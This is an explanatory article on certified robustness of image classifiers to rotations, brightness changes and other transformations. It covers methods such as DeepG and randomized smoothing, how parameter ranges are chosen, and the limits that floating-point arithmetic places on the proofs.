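# Certified robustness to image transformations and real-world visual change

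## What a certificate for an image transformation says

A certificate of robustness to an image transformation is a mathematical proof that a neural network's answer for one image stays the same under every change of a given kind up to a given size, such as every rotation of up to 10 degrees or every brightness shift of up to a tenth of the pixel scale. Researchers began working seriously on such proofs around 2019, after several groups had shown that a modest rotation or change of contrast could make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer. The proofs appeal to industries that must justify their software before they use it. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA developed a faster way to compute the proofs, intended eventually for networks that detect the runway during landing.

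A camera on an aircraft or a car does not take rotated copies of a stored picture. The camera moves, the light changes, rain falls, and the sensor's electronics process the signal before any network receives it. How far a proof about stored pictures applies to the pictures such a camera will take depends on exactly what the proof covers.

### Images, scores and transformation families

A greyscale image is an array of numbers, one per pixel, commonly from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel. An image classifier is a function f that takes such an array and returns a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The margin for a class is its score minus the highest score among the other classes. When the image changes, the answer stays the same as long as the margin for the original answer stays above zero.

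A transformation is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. If x is the starting image and κ (kappa) stands for the parameters, then g_x(κ) is the resulting image. Changing brightness and contrast takes two parameters. In the version Balunović, Baader and colleagues used in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), every pixel value ξ becomes αξ + β, where α stretches or compresses the contrast and β shifts the whole picture towards white or black. The transformation family is the set of images the formula produces from x as κ runs over a range B.

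Rotation has only one parameter, the angle, but its formula is more awkward because the picture turns while the pixel grid stays fixed. For each pixel of the new image, the program works out where that point was in the old one. The point usually falls between four old pixels, so the program takes an average of those four, weighted toward the nearer ones. This is called bilinear interpolation.

### The statement and its four choices

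Let c be the class that the network assigns to x. A certificate for x, g and B is a proof of the following:

*for every κ in B, and for every class j other than c: f_c(g_x(κ)) > f_j(g_x(κ)).*

A certificate for an image transformation guarantees that the predicted class stays the same for a particular image and formula at every parameter value in the range. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) formulate this as a minimisation problem of finding the smallest margin anywhere in the range and checking that it is positive.

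Unlike a test, a certificate covers every parameter value in a given range. Mohapatra and colleagues give the example of testing a million evenly spaced angles between 0 and 90 degrees. Even if the network is right at 30 degrees and again at 30.00009 degrees, it could be wrong at some angle between them. No finite number of tests can rule this out, because an angle can take infinitely many values. When a parameter can take only finitely many values, as with shifts by whole pixels, a computer can try them all, which amounts to a proof.

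Most methods give a deterministic guarantee. Others use randomized smoothing (a majority vote over randomly changed copies of the input) and give a guarantee at a stated confidence level. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses smoothing and sets the error level at 0.1%. Its guarantee applies to the voting classifier, not the network inside it.

People make four choices when they state a certificate for an image transformation: the starting image, the formula for the transformation, the range of its parameters and the property that must hold. Any of these can differ from the conditions in which a camera is used, so each should be examined separately.

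The starting image is a particular array of numbers. Cohen and colleagues treat each image separately, as is usual in the field, so a proof for one photograph of a road sign does not cover the next photograph of the same sign, taken a moment later from a metre closer. In practice, the starting images come from standard test collections such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

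The formula for a transformation determines which changed images a certificate covers, and "brightness and contrast" can refer to more than one formula. Li and colleagues add the brightness shift b first and then multiply by a contrast factor e^k, so the shift in the final image is b times that factor. In αξ + β, the contrast factor α does not scale the shift β. Mohapatra and colleagues also clip any result below 0 or above 1. The same brightness and contrast ranges can therefore describe different sets of images. Rotation also requires a choice of formula, because turning a square image leaves its corners without data. Li and colleagues black out everything outside the largest centred circle, while Mohapatra and colleagues extend the image's border outwards. A camera that actually rotated would capture more of the scene there. Because of interpolation, two successive rotations of 15 degrees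 give a slightly different image from one of 30, as Li and colleagues point out.

The range is an interval such as −10° to 10°, or a box of intervals when there are several parameters. Some methods take the range as given and try to prove the statement over all of it. Mohapatra and colleagues instead look for the largest range over which they can prove it. Neither procedure depends on what the numbers correspond to outside the computer.

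The usual property is that the class stays the same. Cohen and colleagues state a more general form, which requires the output to stay within some permitted set. This also covers networks such as runway detectors, which have to report a location rather than a class label. They work on classifiers for now and name object detection as the next step. When c is the class that the network predicts, as in the definition above, the proof can succeed even if the prediction is wrong. For example, a network may classify a truck as a ship at every angle from −10° to 10°.

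### Why a limit on each pixel was not enough

Before 2019, most certificates allowed each pixel to change by up to a small amount ε, independently of the others, and proved that no combination of such changes altered the model's answer. Balunović and colleagues knew of just one earlier method that certified robustness to geometric changes, and it covered only rotation.

Limits of this kind suit faint noise or an attacker's imperceptible edits, but they fit natural changes badly. If a sharp edge between black and white moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along the edge go from 0 to 1, the largest possible change, while the picture as a whole looks the same. A per-pixel limit that allowed this shift would have to be 1, which would also allow every possible image, including pictures of other things. A change of brightness is gentler but still alters all the pixels at once. Li and colleagues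 report that random brightness changes within ±40% cut a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 74.4% to about 20%, even though a person could still easily recognize the pictures.

The newer certificates rely on such changes having few parameters. A rotated photograph may differ from the original in a hundred thousand pixel values, but one angle determines them all. Mohapatra and colleagues show that the older kind of certificate is a special case of the same definition, in which every pixel has its own parameter.

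### A worked example with three pixels

An image of three pixels is enough to go through a certificate from start to finish. Let the image be x = (0.2, 0.8, 0.8), one dark pixel and two bright ones, and let the classifier choose between two classes, A and B. Suppose that its score for A minus its score for B is

m = 2x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁ − 1.

On the original image, m = 1.6 + 0.8 − 0.4 − 1 = 1, so the answer is A. Now change brightness and contrast with x′ = αx + β, where α lies in [0.8, 1.1] and β in [−0.1, 0.1]. The new pixels are 0.2α + β, 0.8α + β and 0.8α + β. Put them into the formula for m:

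m = 2(0.8α + β) + (0.8α + β) − 2(0.2α + β) − 1 = 2α + β − 1.

This expression grows with α and with β, so its smallest value over the range is at α = 0.8 and β = −0.1, where m = 1.6 − 0.1 − 1 = 0.5. The margin is therefore always positive, so the answer is A for all of the infinitely many images in the range, and the image is certified. (The new pixel values all lie between 0.06 and 0.98, so cutting off at 0 and 1 would make no difference.) Real networks are far from linear in their pixels, and finding a safe lower limit for their margin takes much more elaborate methods.

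The older kind of certificate lets each pixel move by up to ε independently. On the same classifier, the worst case lowers x₂ and x₃ and raises x₁, which reduces the margin by 2ε + ε + 2ε = 5ε. The margin starts at 1, so a certificate exists for any limit below 0.2. But the darkest image in the brightness and contrast family changes the second pixel from 0.8 to 0.54, so a per-pixel limit must be at least 0.26 to cover the family. That limit also includes the image (0.46, 0.54, 0.54), where m = −0.3 and the answer is B. No α between 0.8 and 1.1 can produce this image, but its presence prevents the per-pixel method from certifying the set. However, a per-pixel limit of 0.15 covers irregular noise that αx + β cannot produce, so neither certificate implies the other.

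The certificate proves that the classifier answers A for these three pixel values, under this formula, for every α and β in this rectangle. The proof does not depend on the object in front of the camera, so it is just as valid if the object belongs to class B. It does not cover a second exposure that reads (0.25, 0.79, 0.82), which needs its own calculation. Whoever set the problem chose the bounds 0.8 and 1.1, and they are not tied to an hour of the day or a thickness of cloud. With β at −0.1, the answer stays A for any α above 0.55, but the certificate gives no information for α below 0.8. Because α and β act on all three pixels alike, the certificate also does not cover a shadow across part of the scene, which can be enough to change this classifier's answer.

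### Certified accuracy

A certificate covers one image, so researchers summarise many of them using certified accuracy. This is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds over the whole parameter range. Requiring correct classification excludes cases like the truck that the network consistently misclassifies. It also means that certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the share of unchanged images that the network classifies correctly.

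Some papers report the share of all test images that received a proof, while others report the share of correctly classified images that did. Cohen and colleagues give an example with 100 handwritten digits and rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. The network classified 98 of the digits correctly, and an earlier method produced proofs for 91. That is 91% of all the test images, but the paper that introduced the method divides by the 98 correct ones and reports 92.9%. The gap is wider when the network is less accurate. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, Balunović and colleagues discard misclassified images and report 87.8%. When Cohen and colleagues ran the same method on 100 images, the network classified 74 correctly and 65 received a proof, so they report 65%. The two results agree, since 65 out of 74 is 87.8%, and the difference of more than twenty points comes only from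 the denominators.

A missing certificate may mean that some angle in the range changes the answer, or that the method was too coarse to find a proof that exists. On the digits above, Cohen and colleagues certified 86 images with one setting of their tool and 98 with a finer one, for the same network. For changes inside the family, the network's accuracy on those test images is therefore at least as high as its certified accuracy, and may be higher.

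### The operating conditions and the safety argument

People who approve vehicles or aircraft work with terms such as "operational design domain" and "safety case" rather than with pixel formulas. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to function. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), which takes its definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016, lists restrictions of environment, geography and time of day among these conditions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment.

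The first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, is built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under guidance from the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a developer has to show that the vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. These conditions, called the operational design domain, might be "daylight, light rain, below 60 km/h", while a certificate might cover "α from 0.8 to 1.1". Before the certificate can serve as evidence about that domain, someone has to work out which values of α daylight and light rain produce, and whether any value of α produces the same image as rain.

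## How the certificates are computed and how far they reach

The three-pixel classifier was easy to certify by hand because its margin was a short formula in α and β. For a rotated photograph and a full-sized network, the margin is an irregular curve, and finding its exact lowest point takes too much computation. Some researchers instead enclose all the rotated images in a larger, simpler set and prove that the network gives the same answer everywhere in that set. Others replace the network's single answer with a vote over its answers on randomly rotated copies of the image, and derive a guarantee from the winning answer's share of the votes.

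### Enclosing the rotated images

Balunović and colleagues based their tool, DeepG, on enclosure, and they explain it with a handwritten digit. They measure positions from the centre of the image, with neighbouring pixels two units apart. To find the value of the pixel at (5, 1) after a 45-degree rotation, the program rotates that position back by 45 degrees to (2.83, 4.24), which lies between four pixels of the original image, at (1, 3), (3, 3), (1, 5) and (3, 5). Bilinear interpolation gives these pixels weights of about 0.03, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.57, and the new pixel's value is the weighted average of their values, about 0.30.

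As the rotation angle changes, the point sampled from the original image for a given pixel moves along an arc, and the pixel's value follows a curve. The curve is smooth while the point stays among the same four pixels, and it can have a kink where the point crosses to another four. A rotated image has one such curve for each pixel, and a single angle determines the position on all of them.

The method that preceded DeepG kept only a lower and an upper limit for each pixel over the whole range of transformations. This ignores how pixels change together, so the resulting set includes images in which one pixel has its value for a rotation of 0 degrees and its neighbour has its value for 30 degrees. On MNIST digits shifted by up to two pixels in each direction, DeepG certified 77% of the correctly classified images, while the older method certified none.

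DeepG encloses each curve between two straight lines, aθ + b below and Aθ + B above, where θ is the rotation angle. At any angle, the pixel's value can then lie only between the lines, which keeps the set close to the real rotations. DeepG finds the lower line in three steps.

The computation begins by sampling the pixel's value at several angles θ between 0 and π/4 radians (45 degrees). In the example, the angles are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, and the pixel's values there are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The program then finds the line that stays at or below all five points and as close to them as possible on average, which is 1.07 − 0.90θ.

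This line is only a guess, because the curve may dip below it between the samples. DeepG bounds the dip using a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the gap between curve and line changes by at most L per unit of angle. If the gap is r in the middle of a stretch of angles, it is at least r − L × (half the length of the stretch) throughout the stretch. DeepG keeps dividing the stretch with the worst bound until it knows the largest dip to within a chosen tolerance. In the example, the dip is 0.08 and the tolerance is 0.02.

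Finally, the program lowers the line by the sum of the two, to 0.97 − 0.90θ. This line is below the curve at every angle from 0 to 45 degrees, including angles that were not sampled. An unlucky sample leads to a larger correction and a line that encloses the curve less tightly, but the result is still correct. The program computes the upper line the same way, except that it raises the line instead of lowering it.

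Super-DeepG, a 2026 tool by Cohen and colleagues, follows the same steps but computes them differently. DeepG finds the first line by solving a separate optimisation problem for every pixel. Cohen and colleagues proved that the best line must touch at least one sampled point, since a line strictly below all of them could move up and fit better. Super-DeepG therefore uses a formula to calculate the best slope through each sampled point, then keeps the best line. For the correction, it divides the range into equal stretches from the start. With a range of one degree and a Lipschitz constant of 29, which they used for MNIST rotations, 250 stretches give a correction of about 0.001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

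A graphics processor can do all of this for every pixel at once. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, the time per image fell from 211 seconds with DeepG to 0.40 seconds, a factor of 526. Part of the speedup comes from the hardware, because DeepG has no version for graphics processors and ran on an ordinary 20-core machine.

A straight line can't follow a curve closely over a wide range of angles, so these tools divide the whole range into parts and prove robustness on each part separately. This takes much more computation when a transformation has several parameters. A grid with 100 divisions per parameter has 100 cells for rotation, 10,000 for a shift in two directions and 100 million for a combination of four one-parameter changes.

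### From pixel bounds to a bound on the answer

A separate program called a verifier uses the two lines for each pixel to bound the network's scores. A typical network alternates between weighted sums and ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Weighted sums are easy to handle. To bound 2x₁ − 3x₂ from below, the verifier takes the lower line for x₁ and the upper line for x₂.

ReLU has a bend at zero, so the verifier has to enclose it between straight lines as well. If the input z ranges from −1 to 3, the line 0.75(z + 1) bounds ReLU from above and meets it at both ends, but at z = 0 the line gives 0.75 and ReLU gives 0. Errors like this build up from layer to layer. At the last layer, the verifier has a lower bound on the margin that holds at every angle in that part of the range. If the bound is positive for every part, the image is certified. DeepG's verifier, DeepPoly,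 and Super-DeepG's verifier, CROWN, both work this way.

Cohen and colleagues report the following results for rotation. The certified share is out of all test images.

| Network | Range | Test images | Correct without rotation | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, from the DeepG study | ±30° | 100 | 98% | 98% | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, from the DeepG study | ±10° | 100 | 74% | 65% | 1.90 s |
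| TinyImageNet, no geometric training | ±5° | 100 | 59% | 18% | 3.73 s |
| MNIST, trained for geometric certification | ±30° | 10,000 | 99.2% | 94.3% | 0.17 s |
| CIFAR-10, trained for geometric certification | ±10° | 10,000 | 80.5% | 63.1% | 0.97 s |
| TinyImageNet, trained for geometric certification | ±5° | 10,000 | 26.0% | 13.0% | 1.28 s |

TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The ranges differ because researchers choose them separately for each collection, so the rows do not show how much harder photographs are than digits at the same angle. The results on 100 images are also imprecise. If those images were a random sample, a count of 18 would be consistent with a true share between about 12% and 27%.

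Training for certification can reduce accuracy, as the two TinyImageNet rows show. The network trained this way recognises only 26% of the unrotated photographs, though half of its correct answers come with a proof, compared with fewer than a third for the other network. Someone choosing a network for a camera would probably still prefer the one that is right 59% of the time.

Larger networks are slower to verify. Balunović and colleagues certified two CIFAR-10 networks with the widely used ResNet design, for rotations of up to 2 degrees either way. The smaller network, with 312,000 neurons, classified 83.8% of images correctly, and 91.1% of those were certified. Verification took 528 seconds per image. The larger network, with 558,000 neurons, took 1,652 seconds per image. It was trained with a method designed to make proofs easy, and it classified only 40.2% of images correctly.

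### When no proof is found

A proof can fail because the network gives a wrong answer at some angle or because the proof method was too coarse. A search for such an angle can confirm the first cause, since anyone can check the error by rotating the image and running the network. If the search finds none, the image remains undecided.

Balunović and colleagues ran a search of this kind alongside their proofs, trying 100 random transformations per image. For the CIFAR-10 network in the table, the search found errors on 8 of the 74 correctly classified images (10.8%). Proofs exist for 65, leaving 1 undecided. So no tool could certify more than 66 of the 100 images for this network, and Super-DeepG certifies 65.

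The search found no errors on the MNIST network. Twelve digits were safe even though Super-DeepG could certify them only at its finer setting, which uses one-degree parts instead of six-degree parts.

This effect can be large with FGV, a fast tool that uses intervals instead of lines. On the CIFAR-10 network, Cohen and colleagues ran FGV on smaller and smaller parts of the rotation range, down to two millionths of a degree. The share of images it certified stopped rising at 23%, even at 443 seconds per image. Super-DeepG certified 65% of the same images in under two seconds each. A reader who saw only the 23% might wrongly conclude that the network fails on most rotated images.

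In some experiments, most of the correctly classified images are undecided, with neither a proof of robustness nor a known error. Balunović and colleagues combined scaling by up to 5%, rotation by up to 5 degrees and small changes of contrast and brightness on MNIST. They proved robustness for 34% of the correctly classified images, and a random search found no errors in the other 66%. But 100 random tries over four parameters could easily miss a small region where the network fails. On TinyImageNet, Cohen and colleagues have no certificate for 41 of the 59 correctly classified images. They report no search for errors, so we can't tell from their results how many of the 41 are real failures.

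Some verifiers always reach a decision, given enough time. They divide the problem until each part is either proved or refuted, but the time they need can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Even when they finish, a violation they find may be an image that lies between the pixel bounds but is not a rotation of the original at any angle. A violation counts as a failure under rotation only if some actual angle reproduces it.

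Looseness also affects comparisons between networks. Balunović and colleagues trained one MNIST architecture in several ways and tried to certify shifts of up to two pixels:

| Training | Error found by search | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| With randomly shifted images | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| With shifted images and worst-case pixel noise | 1.0% | 77.0% |

Training on shifted images made the network much more reliable. Adding pixel noise as well reduced the errors found by only 3 percentage points but raised the certified share by more than 30. Most of that rise probably came from the network becoming easier to analyse, since a network that ignores small pixel changes also tolerates loose pixel bounds. Certified accuracy therefore depends on both how steady the network is and how easily a particular tool can prove it.

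### Voting over random rotations

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's predictions. For rotation, the program rotates the image by random angles drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then runs the network on each rotated copy. The "smoothed" classifier returns the class predicted most often.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended an earlier theorem about pixel noise to this case. Suppose that the leading class gets at least a share p_A of the votes and every other class gets at most p_B. Then the vote has the same winner after any rotation by an angle γ with

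|γ| ≤ (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.16) is about −1. With σ = 30 degrees and a vote of 84% to 16%, the guarantee covers rotations of up to about 30 degrees.

This works because rotating the image by γ beforehand shifts the whole bell curve of angles by γ. If γ is small compared with σ, the old and new curves overlap so much that the vote shares can change only by a limited amount, whatever the network does at individual angles. The method needs only the network's answers, so it works for networks that are too large for the verifiers described above. The shares are estimated from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with 99% confidence in this study. If the vote is too close to call at that level,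 the classifier gives no answer.

The argument assumes that rotating an image twice gives the same result as rotating it once by the sum of the two angles. Interpolation makes this false. For example, moving the row of pixels (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) half a pixel to the right averages each pixel with its left neighbour, which gives (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Moving it another half pixel gives (0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25). Moving the original row one whole pixel gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The two half-pixel moves put the bright spot in the same place but blur it.

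Fischer and colleagues measure this difference as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, which is 0.61 for the five-pixel row. They find a number E that the difference almost never exceeds, then make the network insensitive to any pixel change of size E by taking a second vote over copies with random pixel noise. For an MNIST digit, they draw 200 angles and 10,000 noisy copies at each, which requires two million runs of a small network and takes about 22 seconds. They also black out the corners of each image and blur it slightly to make E smaller. The guarantee applies only if the deployed system prepares its images the same way.

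Li and colleagues separate transformations that compose exactly from those that do not. Brightness, contrast and Gaussian blur compose exactly (two successive blurs, for example, equal one stronger blur), so a single vote over the parameter is enough. Rotation and scaling do not, and the paper treats them much as DeepG does. For rotation, it computes the rotated image at many angles across the range and uses a Lipschitz bound to limit how far any rotated image in between can be from the nearest computed one. It then applies smoothing with pixel noise to certify a region around each computed image large enough to cover the gaps.

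With this method, Li and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, in the 2021 version of their paper. For the same rotations, and on 1,000 test images each, Fischer and colleagues reached 85% on MNIST, 25% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into 10 broad classes. On the full ImageNet they reached between 6% and 16%, depending on the strength of the guarantee. Their networks trained to withstand pixel noise classified 38% of unrotated ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76% for a standard network.

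The certified figure ranged from 6% to 16%, depending on what was guaranteed. When Fischer and colleagues chose E large enough to hold for at least 99% of new photographs, they certified 6%. With an E that holds for 75% of new photographs, they certified 12%. Calculating E separately for each test photograph gave 16%, but that guarantee does not extend to any particular new photograph. All the ImageNet figures, unlike those for MNIST and CIFAR-10, rely on 10 random angles, because finding the worst interpolation error over all angles was too slow on large images. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the ImageNet result formally covers only random rotations and not the worst one.

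The guarantees apply only to the voting classifier, so a system has to run the vote on every image. Even the simplest version, with 1,000 rotated copies and no correction for interpolation, took more than 5 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a computer with two graphics cards, and a camera on a vehicle takes many pictures in that time.

### The original image and the received image

Nearly all of these certificates start from an unrotated test image and cover its rotations. In use, the system may receive an image that is already rotated, without access to the original. This makes no difference for pixel noise, because if the received image is within a distance r of the original, the original is also within r of the received image. Fischer and colleagues point out that rotation lacks this symmetry. Rotating the received image back does not restore the original, because interpolation has already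 mixed its pixels, so a certificate around the received image might not include the original.

One proposed method starts from the received image and the range of possible angles. A program calculates limits on the pixel values of every original that could have produced the image, then bounds the interpolation error for all of those originals together. On MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10 degrees, the smoothed classifier was right on 82%. For 81%, the program could certify that the original would have received the same answer. The bounds are loose for larger images, and the main study reports results only on MNIST.

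A certificate also covers only images produced by the interpolation rule it assumes, which is usually bilinear. If software copies the nearest old pixel instead, a range of angles produces only finitely many images, and a computer can check them all. Fischer and colleagues cite an earlier method that did this for ImageNet rotations of up to 2 degrees in 714 seconds per image. Ordinary image files also round each pixel value to one of 256 levels. Fischer and colleagues include this rounding in E, but the formula that DeepG certifies has no rounding step, so a rotated picture saved in such a file may be slightly outside the certified set.

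### The network in the proof and the network on the device

Certificates are defined for a network that computes with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of every operation. In the common 32-bit format, calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. In the 64-bit format the answer is 1. The order also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

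Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such rounding can invalidate a proof. Given a trained network and a supposedly exact verifier, they efficiently found inputs that contradicted the verifier's robustness results. This was possible because the verifiers they studied did not model rounding accurately.

Several verifiers now account for rounding by widening their bounds until these are certain to contain the exact real-number result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this still doesn't guarantee what a device will output, because the device does not output the exact result. They took an MNIST network and added a few neurons that calculate sums like the one above. The results of these sums depend on the number format or the order of operations, and the extra neurons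 use this to make the network give wrong answers under chosen conditions. One such network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics processor, classified 98.11% correctly when it handled ten images at a time and 0.11% when it handled them one by one.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on the altered networks. These included DeepPoly, which DeepG relies on, and a successor of CROWN. All eight missed the network that responds to the number format and the one with the best-hidden response to the order of operations. However, none of the eight computing environments in the study triggered that second response.

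Someone built these networks to deceive the verifiers, whereas in an ordinary network rounding usually changes the scores very slightly, which matters only where the margin is close to zero. A developer who reports the size of the proved margin, not only that it is positive, helps others judge this risk. The experiment matters more for a network from an outside supplier, since a certificate from these verifiers would not rule out a hidden switch.

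Szász and colleagues think the problem is manageable if the device always performs the same operations in the same order, with the same precision and rounding mode, and the verifier follows them exactly, but they do not offer such a verifier. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents a check designed to remain sound when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic.

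Programming errors can also undermine a certificate. Fischer and colleagues corrected the results they first published in 2020 because of a mistake in their code, and they thank two of the researchers behind TSS for pointing it out.

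## How the parameter ranges are chosen

A certificate for rotations of up to 10 degrees is equally valid whether a camera never tilts more than 1 degree or often tilts 40, but its value as evidence about either camera depends on why researchers chose 10 degrees. Researchers have mostly picked ranges within which the changes look harmless to the eye, or reused earlier ranges to make results comparable. Some recent work instead derives ranges from experiments on human vision or from how aircraft fly.

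### Where the customary ranges came from

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) already used the range of ±30 degrees in a study of attacks, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, where they searched for rotations and shifts that make a classifier fail. They also allowed shifts of roughly 10% of the image size in each direction, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. For each image they tried 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The worst combination for each image cut accuracy from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

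They kept the range small so that the changed images would still look natural, because an error matters less if a person could not recognise the picture either. They acknowledge that "visually similar" has no precise definition, and that writing one would require a formal account of human perception, so the figure of 30 degrees rests on judgement. They justify studying shifts by noting that real objects are not always perfectly centred, but this is not a basis for choosing how large the shifts should be.

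Pei, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, tried to rule out errors, not just find them. They checked what they called "real-world safety properties", such as that a self-driving car's steering angle should stay about the same on the same road when the light changes. Their tool, VeriVis, described earlier, checks all of the finitely many images a range of angles can produce. It can do the same for brightness and contrast because stored images have whole-number pixel values.

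VeriVis handles twelve kinds of change. The table shows six of them, with the number of different images to check for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and the average time for VGG-19, a large image classifier.

| Change | Range | Images to check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (added to each pixel, scale 0–255) | −100 to 100 | 200 | 5 s |
| Shift | −10 to 10 pixels | 400 | 9 s |
| Contrast (multiplies each pixel) | 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 225 s |
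| Rotation | −2° to 2° | 95,496 | 715 s |
| Scaling | 0.99 to 1.01 | 244,036 | 1,799 s |
| Shear (slanting the image) | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 | 1,864 s |

Pei and colleagues do not explain these ranges in their main text, but the running times may explain the narrow ones. The number of rotated images grows roughly in proportion to the range, so ±30 degrees would take about three hours per photograph. Checking brightness takes little computation, and its range is wide enough to turn mid-grey almost white or almost black.

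The image of a flat road sign facing the camera grows in inverse proportion to the sign's distance, so the sign looks 1% larger from 49.5 metres away than from 50. A car at 60 km/h covers that half metre in 0.03 seconds, about the time between two frames of ordinary video. The certified scaling range therefore covers about as much change in the sign's size as occurs from one frame to the next.

Pei and colleagues did consider realism when they chose the kinds of change. They left mirror images out of the tests on steering networks because a mirrored road is not a realistic input. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022), Yang, Laurel and colleagues built FGV and a method of training networks for certification. They also cite real-world scaling and rotation as motivation, and they verify a network for autonomous driving. Rotation certainly arises in driving, but whether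 it reaches 2, 10 or 30 degrees depends on the vehicle.

Researchers often reuse the set-up of earlier papers. Cohen and colleagues used the networks and evaluation protocols of previous papers so that their results would be directly comparable. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced a search tool called GeoRobust, reused MNIST and CIFAR-10 models that Li and colleagues had released. This is good practice for comparing tools, because their speed and precision can be compared only on the same task. It also means that a range chosen for one demonstration can become the standard without anyone having to justify it again.

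### Why harder images get smaller ranges

Cohen and colleagues certify rotations of up to 30 degrees for handwritten digits, 10 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for TinyImageNet. How far a camera tilts doesn't depend on whether its pictures belong to ten classes or 200, so the smaller ranges need another explanation.

Engstrom and colleagues used 30 degrees for all three of their datasets. Two papers that use randomized smoothing, by Li and colleagues and by Fischer and colleagues, also certified ±30 degrees on ImageNet, although few images passed. The narrow ranges appear in work that encloses the rotated images between straight lines. This method has to divide the range much more finely for photographs than for digits. Cohen and colleagues used one-degree parts for the digits and 0.02-degree parts for TinyImageNet, which makes 500 parts for ±5 degrees.

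Computing time alone does not explain the limit. If each part of the range took the same time to check, ±30 degrees on TinyImageNet would take about 22 seconds per image instead of 3.7. Even at ±5 degrees, only 18 of 100 photographs had a certificate, and a wider range cannot raise that number because it includes the narrower one.

Some certificates are missing because the network makes real errors, as the random search on CIFAR-10 showed. So researchers choose smaller angles on photographs because of both the networks' errors and the looseness of the proofs. Cohen and colleagues give no physical reason for the smaller angles.

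The pattern does not hold for every transformation. Cohen and colleagues use the same shearing range on all three datasets. Their scaling range is half as wide for CIFAR-10 as for MNIST, but equally wide for TinyImageNet and MNIST.

### How often each value occurs

A parameter range sets a minimum and a maximum but does not specify how likely the values between them are. Suppose that a certificate covers camera rolls within ±10 degrees, where roll is the camera's tilt around the direction in which it points, and that the roll follows a normal distribution with mean 0. About 12 pictures in 1,000 fall outside the certified range if the standard deviation is 4 degrees, and about 211 do if it is 8 degrees, although the certificate is the same in both cases.

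An aircraft stays tilted for many seconds during a turn, so its camera may take hundreds of consecutive pictures for which no proof exists.

Ignoring how often each angle occurs can also make a network look worse than it is. With a standard deviation of 4 degrees, the roll lies between 9.5 and 10 degrees, to either side, only 0.5% of the time, and between 0.5 and 1 degree 9.8% of the time. A network that errs in only one of these bands loses its certificate for ±10 degrees, whichever band it is, though errors in the inner band would occur about twenty times as often.

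The range is also relative to the starting image. If the camera was tilted by 4 degrees when it took a test photograph, a certificate for ±10 degrees covers true rolls from −6 to 14 degrees. To work out how much of a camera's use a set of certificates covers, a developer needs to know the roll of each test photograph as well as the distribution of rolls in service. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet do not record the roll of each image.

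### Several changes at once

Cameras rarely meet one change at a time, and separate certificates do not add up to a joint one. Let a be the rotation as a fraction of its maximum and b the darkening as a fraction of its maximum, so that both lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that a network's margin is

m = 1 − 0.6a − 0.6b.

The smallest margin is 0.4 under rotation alone or darkening alone, so the image is certified against each separately. With both at their maximum, the margin is −0.2 and the network misclassifies the image. It does so wherever a + b is more than about 1.67, which is 5.6% of the square of possible combinations. Testing one change at a time would find none of these errors.

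Engstrom and colleagues found images that were classified correctly under every rotation and every shift they tried separately, but not under the two together. Pei and colleagues combined blur, brightness and shifts on ten images and counted more failures than the product of the separate counts. This is weaker evidence, because a blur that causes an error on its own is counted again for every harmless brightness value paired with it.

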